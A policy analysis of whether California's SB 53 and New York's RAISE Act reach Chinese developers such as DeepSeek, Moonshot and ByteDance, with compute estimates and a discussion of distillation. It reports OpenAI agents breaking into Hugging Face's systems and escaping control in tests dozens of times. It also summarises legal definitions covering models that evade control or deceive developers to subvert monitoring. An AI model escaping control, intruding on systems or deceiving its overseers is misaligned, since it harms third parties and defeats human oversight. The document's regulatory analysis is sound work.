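# Whether California and New York Frontier AI Laws Reach Chinese Model Developers

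## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and of whom

California and New York have each passed a law on frontier models, the common name for the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers of frontier models to publish basic facts about the models and to report serious incidents to the state. Developers with large revenues must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

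Neither law mentions nationality. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of large models, and people in both states can use their models. It is much less clear whether the two laws apply to those companies, or what either state could do if a Chinese developer ignored them.

### The complaint about American firms and Chinese rivals

The question is part of a wider argument over whether states should regulate AI at all. Critics hold that state laws bind American developers and leave Chinese rivals free. Much of the opposition is about cost and competitiveness in general. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants national rules to replace the patchwork of state ones. He argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that regulation must keep pace "without undermining American innovation" and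 that the United States must remain the global leader in AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis from before the bill passed, lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, along with three more business associations that would drop their opposition only if legislators amended the bill.

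The argument about China adds that the law gives a Chinese company a competitive advantage if it can ignore these duties without consequence while an American company with a comparable model has to pay to comply.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why that worry is plausible. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026. In the announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), his office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The case centres on an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,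 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control during tests on more than 80 occasions, of which it had made only 27 public. A state would be very unlikely to get that kind of answer from a company whose staff and records are all in China.

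Still, the suit is poor evidence about the frontier laws because its claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which apply to businesses of every kind.

Defenders of the two laws reply that the texts are neutral, since the duties depend on a model's size and its developer's revenue, and that the burden is light. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, argue that because New York largely copied California, developers do not face the substantial extra compliance burden that advocates of federal preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) had predicted. The Assembly committee's staff called SB 53 "very light-touch", and its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, said it would demonstrate "that safety does not stifle success". Support has also come from the right. In the American Enterprise Institute's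 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey describes mandated transparency as "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

These replies address only part of the complaint. Neutral wording does not help a state that cannot enforce its law abroad. A light burden does reduce the competitive harm, because a rival that escapes it gains only a small advantage. But a gap in coverage would still leave the two states without incident reports about Chinese models that their residents use.

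### How the two laws came to match

SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. The legislature narrowed the bill further before passing it. The changes listed in the Assembly committee's analysis include removing independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

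New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed a ban on large developers deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as well as a requirement for an annual outside audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law's main definitions as nearly verbatim from California's. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law.

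### Whom the laws cover

Both laws define a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training.

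A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The definition includes a developer who intends to use that much computing power, so some duties can begin before the model is finished. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

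None of these definitions depends on where a company has its headquarters. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines "person" to include individuals, firms, companies, corporations and any other nongovernmental organization, with no condition about the place of incorporation. Its exemption for academic research does depend on location. It covers accredited colleges and universities in New York State, but not those in other states or countries.

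The drafters, however, seem to have had American companies in mind. Both laws let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They do not list compliance with foreign law, so a Chinese company with secrecy obligations at home would have to justify its redactions on one of the other grounds.

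Four Chinese developers matter most for the question:

- DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, became widely known in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family of models.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and the chatbot of the same name.
- ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the models behind it.

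California's legislators knew of at least one of them, since the Assembly committee's analysis gives R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the analysis uses the term loosely to mean "most advanced", so the mention does not establish that R1 meets the statutory test of 10^26 operations.

### What developers must do

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has the duties in the middle column below. A large frontier developer also has those in the right-hand column.

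| Subject | Every frontier developer | Added for a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report giving the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use | Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
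| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York); in both, alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No addition |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Make no such statement about compliance with the framework |
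| Managing catastrophic risk | No duty | Write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework; review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Models in internal use | No duty | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Employees (California only) | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations | Provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports |
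| Filing (New York only) | No duty | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |

A developer below the revenue line has little work to do. The transparency report consists of seven facts, which the developer may publish in a model card, the short technical document that often accompanies a release. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

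The frontier AI framework is a heavier obligation. A large developer must describe in it, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. In both states, companies choose their own methods and must then follow them, as Phillips-Robins and Singer explain. The framework must also cover the developer's use of "national standards". The clause doesn't limit that phrase to American standards, though a regulator might well read it that way.

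How much work a company must do to comply depends on what it already does. According to the legislative findings in SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the law mostly makes an existing commitment legally binding. A developer that has never published a framework would have far more to do, whether it is based in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

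Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in both laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few specified things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
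- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report only four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm: death or injury caused by tampering with or stealing model weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

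The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, and the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Those reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust.

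### Whether the laws still stand

Both laws stand as of early December 2026, despite federal efforts to preempt them. Two attempts to bar state AI regulation failed in Congress in 2025. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard meant to override state rules. A leaked draft cited SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the legal authority to override state AI laws, and they consider Congress the most likely route to preemption.

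Members of Congress have produced several proposals since:

- In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft with a three-year preemption of state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the wording that Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes. That phrase would very probably cover both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.
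- In July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards and, according to Ripon Advance, would require independent audits, which both California and New York had dropped.
- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

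None of these has become law. Preemption would also be a poor way to address the complaint about China, because it would lift the state duties from Chinese and American developers alike. Any federal duties that replaced them would also be hard to enforce abroad, although the federal government has more tools than a state for dealing with a foreign company.

SB 53 does not appear to face a lawsuit, and New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. On 10 November 2026, the state opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the statute nor the state's announcement names the companies covered. Each developer therefore has to determine whether the law applies to it. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced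 a dedicated AI enforcement unit, which EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes as a team to police the new law.

### Four separate questions

The claim that these laws bind only American companies runs together several points that need separate answers. A Chinese developer might meet every definition and still have no dealings with New York. Another might sell to thousands of Californians and keep no money or property anywhere in the United States. For any given company there are four questions to ask:

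1. **Is the developer covered?** This depends on how much computing power went into its models and, for the heavier duties, on its revenue and that of its affiliates.
2. **Is the conduct within the state's territory?** New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, while California's contains no such clause.
3. **Can a court hear the case?** A state court needs power over the particular defendant, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction, and for a foreign company that depends on its ties to the state.
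4. **Can a penalty be collected?** A judgment is worth little against a company that has nothing within reach of American courts and no reason to pay.

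## Whether Chinese models cross the compute threshold

Probably no Chinese model released so far took more than 10^26 operations to train. The highest estimate, for Moonshot's Kimi K3, is a little over a fifth of that, and the other models with usable figures are at a tenth or less. The most likely exception is a much larger model that ByteDance was reportedly training in August 2026.

### The usual estimate

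Few developers publish a total for training compute, so outsiders calculate one from the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and it counts again each time the model trains on it. The active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

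The distinction between active and total parameters matters for Chinese models because most of the large ones use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For example, LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion at a time. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that training it took 1.0 × 10^25 operations. If every parameter had been active, training on the same data would have taken 3.4 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold.

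Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, is a simple example because the company published its parameter and token counts. *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Six times their product is about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. A model with the same number of active parameters would need about 520 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

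The formula is rough because it leaves out some of the computation for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones), the routing of tokens to experts, and any repeated calculations. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's current models, describes doing this for selected parts of the network. Even if a developer repeated the whole forward pass, the formula's multiplier would rise only from 6 to 8. A correction of that size could put a model at 80% of the threshold over it, but not a model at 10%.

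### Estimates for the largest models

The table applies the formula to seven models. The last column shows how many tokens a model with the same active parameters would need to reach 10^26 operations.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold | Tokens needed to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 104 billion | Undisclosed; 35 trillion assumed | 2.2 × 10^25 | 22% | 160 trillion |
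| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan) | 48 billion on average | More than 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10% | 350 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% | 340 trillion |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% | 420 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% | 760 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% | 520 trillion |
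| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% | 1,280 trillion |

DeepSeek's figures are the most reliable. Its technical report says only that the training data exceeded 32 trillion tokens, while The Decoder, a technology news site, gives 32 trillion for V4 Flash and 33 trillion for V4 Pro. V4 Pro would have needed about ten times as much data to cross the compute threshold.

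The estimate for K3 is less certain because Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters but no token count. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say that the company has not disclosed its training data, so they assume the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat. Their result is about 2.4 × 10^25, slightly more than the plain formula gives. The true token count could easily be 50% higher or more, but Moonshot would have had to use more than four times the assumed number to reach 10^26 in pretraining alone.

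The rows for Qwen and GLM describe models from 2025 and early 2026, and their successors may have taken considerably more compute. Z.ai, for example, has since reached GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed releases, which makes it harder to follow. When a company doesn't release a model's weights, outsiders may not know how many parameters are active. A model trained on 35 trillion tokens would cross the threshold at about 480 billion active parameters, more than four times as many as K3 has. That would be a big jump for either company, but outsiders can't rule it out for an unpublished model.

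The same Epoch AI essay puts DeepSeek's R1, which California's legislative staff had called a frontier model, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, or about 4% of the statutory threshold.

### ByteDance's larger model and unfinished runs

In August 2026 the Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters. Reuters relayed the story on 7 August but could not immediately verify it, and ByteDance did not immediately respond to a request for comment. According to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*, the company intends the model to rival Anthropic's Mythos.

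Ten trillion is presumably the total parameter count, so it doesn't settle whether the model would cross the threshold. Other Chinese models suggest what the active count might be. V4 Pro uses about 3.1% of its parameters for each token and K3 about 3.7%. At those rates, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have between 310 and 370 billion active ones and would cross the threshold after roughly 45 to 55 trillion tokens. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take between 6 and 8 × 10^25 operations, close enough to the threshold that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could push it over.

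To cross the compute threshold, ByteDance would need a training corpus perhaps a third to a half larger than Meituan's, which seems quite feasible for a company of its size. But this estimate relies on a press report of "as many as" 10 trillion parameters and a guess about the model's design. A sparser or smaller model would stay below the threshold.

ByteDance could come under both laws before it finishes the model, because the compute a developer intends to use counts too. If ByteDance planned a run of more than 10^26 operations, it met California's definition as soon as the run began. New York's definition also covers runs a developer has already started, so a run that began in 2026 would count when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

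That rule matters because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. It matters less for a company below the revenue threshold, because its main duty, publishing a transparency report, applies only when it deploys the model.

It is hard for outsiders to establish how much compute a developer intended to use, because the useful evidence would be internal records of how many tokens it planned to use, how many chips it reserved and for how long, and what it budgeted. A company that planned a run just below the threshold and later decided to extend it past the threshold would become a frontier developer when the plan changed. The definitions do not specify how to treat a run that a developer abandons halfway. Read literally, they cover a company that started a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and gave up after a week, because it "initiated" the training,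 though a regulator would have little reason to pursue it.

### What counts as training compute

The estimates above cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The statutory count also includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Compute therefore accumulates from one version to the next. In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash with the same architecture and size as the April preview. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute the improvement to additional post-training, meaning training done after pretraining. Those operations add to Flash's total. If Moonshot keeps building on K3 instead of training a new model from scratch, each new version's total will start at the 2.2 × 10^25 operations already used. Only the developer's own modifications count toward the total, so an American company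 that fine-tunes K3 does not bring Moonshot closer to the threshold.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that most of the time goes into generating the attempts. The stronger reading seems to be that this generation counts as training, because the laws name reinforcement learning as a whole and the model would have nothing to learn from without the attempts. A developer might argue that only the adjustments are training, since any finished model also generates text for its users.

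**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote or rewrote. Moonshot did this for K2 to get more out of its best sources (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Neither law mentions the compute used to produce such text. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six, so generating text with a model of the same size adds about a third to the compute needed to train on that text. If a model of K2's size had written all 15.5 trillion tokens, K2's total would have risen from 3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 operations. The increase is larger if the developer uses a larger model to write the text or discards most of the output.

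**Separately trained teacher models.** K3 is the best example. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in the newsletter genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then distilled all nine into a single model by training it on their outputs. DeepSeek did something similar with V4, whose model card describes separate experts for different domains that were then distilled into one model.

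The compute used for training the teacher models arguably counts toward K3's total, because Moonshot built them to make K3 and K3 would not have its abilities without them. But each teacher is a separate model with its own parameters, and Moonshot could have released any of them separately. The statutory count refers to modifications of an earlier model, and it is not obvious that training a teacher modifies the student. New York's original RAISE Act had a separate test for distilled models, but the amended version dropped it, so the text now gives little guidance.

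Counting the compute used by K3's nine teachers probably would not bring it to the threshold. To raise the total from 2.2 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations, the teachers would have had to use an average of 8.7 × 10^24 each, or 40% of the pretraining estimate. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual machines in which a model practises tasks, across training and evaluation. If K3 had generated a million tokens, its entire context window, in every sandbox and Moonshot had trained on all of that text, generation and training together would have taken about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, for a total of around 6.4 × 10^25. This estimate is generous because a typical session was surely much shorter, but it is not a strict upper limit because it omits reinforcement learning outside the sandboxes.

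If pretraining alone took 7 × 10^25 operations for a model like ByteDance's, the company's status as a frontier developer could depend on whether the compute used for teacher models and generated text also counts toward the threshold.

Experiments and failed runs are easier to exclude because they don't train the model in question, but they use a great deal of compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs made up about 10% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. If K3's final run was a fifth of Moonshot's compute spending on the project, the whole project would have used about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. This estimate is rough because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. Still, a company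 can pass 10^26 operations in total without training a frontier model.

### How much computing power Chinese developers have

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 operations. It projected about 10 such models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its more cautious and more aggressive scenarios gave 10 and 80 for the later date. These are worldwide projections from past trends, so they do not show how many would be Chinese. They also leave out unannounced models, although the laws can cover a developer before it announces anything. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry.

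Epoch AI's April 2026 essay, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, describes many Chinese companies as having about a tenth of the computing power of the leading American ones. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically. The essay tentatively guesses that the gap in overall computing budgets had stayed about the same, but the data are too thin for a firmer estimate.

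The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A tenth of that would be about 5 × 10^25, which is half the threshold and roughly twice the estimate for K3.

Cost explains part of the gap. Denain and Wu assume that a developer rents Nvidia H800 chips at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and gets 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million. Lower-precision arithmetic, which DeepSeek uses, would cut that by about a third. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research and development compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Neither could have paid for such a run without giving up most of its other work. ByteDance and Alibaba are far richer, and Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round,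 so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for them.

Chips are probably a tighter limit. US export controls restrict the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Chinese factories produce fewer chips, and weaker ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

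Even 7% would be enough for one run. If the whole site worked on a single model at 30% of its theoretical speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in about seven weeks, or two to four months after allowing for failures and restarts. The harder part is making so many chips work together on one model for that long. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) guess in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Meituan says it trained one exception, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators.

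Developers have other sources of compute too. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* infers from Moonshot's disclosures that the company used Nvidia chips made for export and chips from a second, unnamed supplier. Others may rent capacity abroad or buy smuggled hardware. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* treats the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Figures for domestic data centres therefore understate what Chinese companies can use, but nobody knows well by how much.

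Estimates for Moonshot's models suggest that Chinese developers could cross the threshold soon. K3 took about seven times as much compute as K2, released a year earlier, again assuming that K3 trained on 35 trillion tokens. A further fivefold increase would put K3's successor at about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, and the chip shortage may slow the next increase. Still, it would be unwise to assume that Chinese developers will stay below a fixed threshold through 2027.

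### Whether a regulator could check the figure

Neither law requires developers to publish their training compute or provides for independent audits that might verify it. A false figure also might not break the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A regulator can download an open-weight model such as V4 Pro or K3 and work out how many parameters are active, which is one of the formula's two inputs. The other input, the number of training tokens, can't be determined from the weights, so the regulator would have to rely on the developer to disclose it. Moonshot's launch announcement, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but doesn't state how much compute was used.

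An investigator can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, then adjusting for the share of time in which the chips did useful work. Meituan, for example, has published the size of its cluster, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that it has not disclosed the run's actual duration, how efficiently the chips worked or how much time it lost to failures. Denain and Wu use a range of 15% to 35% for efficiency, which alone can change the estimate by more than a factor of two. Satellite images help to estimate the capacity of a site such as Horinger, but they can't show which models its owner trained there.

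Hardware figures are sometimes enough to show that a training run fell below the threshold. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could train a model of K3's size in about five days, and that each GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Huawei chips. On those figures, DeepSeek would need well over a year to complete 10^26 operations on its Huawei allocation. But the calculation leaves out DeepSeek's Nvidia chips, which the company appears to reserve for its most important training runs.

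A regulator could also use financial filings to estimate the most compute a company could have used to train any one model. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong, which let Denain and Wu estimate what share went to final runs. Private companies such as DeepSeek publish nothing comparable, and a group as large as ByteDance could report its AI spending together with its other spending.

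Benchmark scores are the weakest evidence of training compute. Epoch AI has used them to look for models above 10^25 operations whose developers disclosed nothing, and it searched two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models. This method works when models with similar scores took similar amounts of compute to train, but K3 is an example of how it can fail. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Moonshot AI reports a score of 93.5% for K3, against 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by scores alone, someone might well place K3 above 10^26 operations, although by the available figures it used less than a quarter of that.

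These methods are good enough for K2 or V4 Pro, where the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion. They would not settle a dispute over a model between half and twice the threshold, which is where ByteDance's may fall. To settle one, a regulator would need training logs that only the developer has, showing how many tokens it used and how long each chip ran.

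## Distilled models and possible changes to the threshold

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer copy much of a strong model's ability with far less compute. New York legislators wrote the original RAISE Act to cover some distilled models, partly with DeepSeek in mind. Their test for such models would probably not have covered DeepSeek, and the amended law dropped the test. Legislators in both states could still extend their laws to more Chinese models by changing the definitions, but no state agency can do so on its own.

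### The original distillation test

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that Governor Hochul signed that December, counted a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also counted a model distilled from one that met those thresholds, if the developer spent more than $5 million on compute for the distillation.

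"Compute cost" meant only the cost of the final training run, priced at the average published rate for US cloud computing when training began. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of this cost. "Knowledge distillation" meant any supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company whose model qualified as a frontier model because of its scale had already spent that much on a single training run. The spending requirement therefore mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled, and it was a high threshold for them.

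### How the test would have applied to DeepSeek V3

DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, slightly above the $5 million threshold. If US cloud prices had been 11% lower than the price DeepSeek used, V3 would have fallen below the threshold.

New York would also have needed to prove that DeepSeek distilled V3 from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and there may not have been one. The first such model in Epoch AI's data, Grok 3, came out two months after V3. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10^25. In June 2025 the blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, still thought Grok 3 was probably the only model above the threshold. So even if DeepSeek had admitted to training V3 on ChatGPT's outputs, the model that produced them was probably too small to count.

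V3 would also have contributed only $5.6 million toward the $100 million total, so DeepSeek would have needed about 18 models of that cost, all distilled from qualifying models, before it had any duties.

Newer models would have been more likely to meet the test. Pretraining Kimi K3 would have cost between $26 million and $123 million at the chip prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, so Moonshot might have reached the total with one to four models of that size. There are also now American models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But New York would have had to show that K3 was smaller than the model it learned from, and American developers generally keep the size of their best models secret. The nine teacher models that Moonshot trained for K3 would not have helped the state's case, because they were probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

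### Allegations of distillation

American developers have made several accusations that are relevant to whether a state could prove distillation. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, OpenAI alleged in early 2025 that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. *The RAISE Act*, an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, connects that accusation with the distillation clause.

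The most detailed claims came a year later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but says the three companies broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions.

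Further accusations followed:

- In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen, in a letter that Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, describe from a Reuters report.
- In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).
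- On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's article.

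China's Ministry of Commerce responded in September, calling the American claims groundless and saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, also in the Global Times). That defends the practice in general without admitting that any particular Chinese model depended on it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some independent researchers were also sceptical, pointing to a lack of evidence, and that some of them credited K3's technical innovations.

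An American developer can tell from its logs that a group of accounts sent millions of similar prompts, and perhaps who controlled the accounts, but not what happened to the answers. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described the 16 million interactions as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". A state would need training records held in China to prove that the answers were used to train V4 or K3.

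Even with those records, the state might have lost on the wording of the act. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. The allegation is still plausible, because a small amount of good data can make a large difference late in training. But the act did not specify how much of a model's training had to come from the larger model, so a court would have had to decide whether distillation "produced" a model that learned mostly from other text.

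### Why New York dropped the test

Hochul signed the act in a deal under which legislators then amended it, an arrangement known in New York as a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that she obtained the deal after reportedly threatening to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's.

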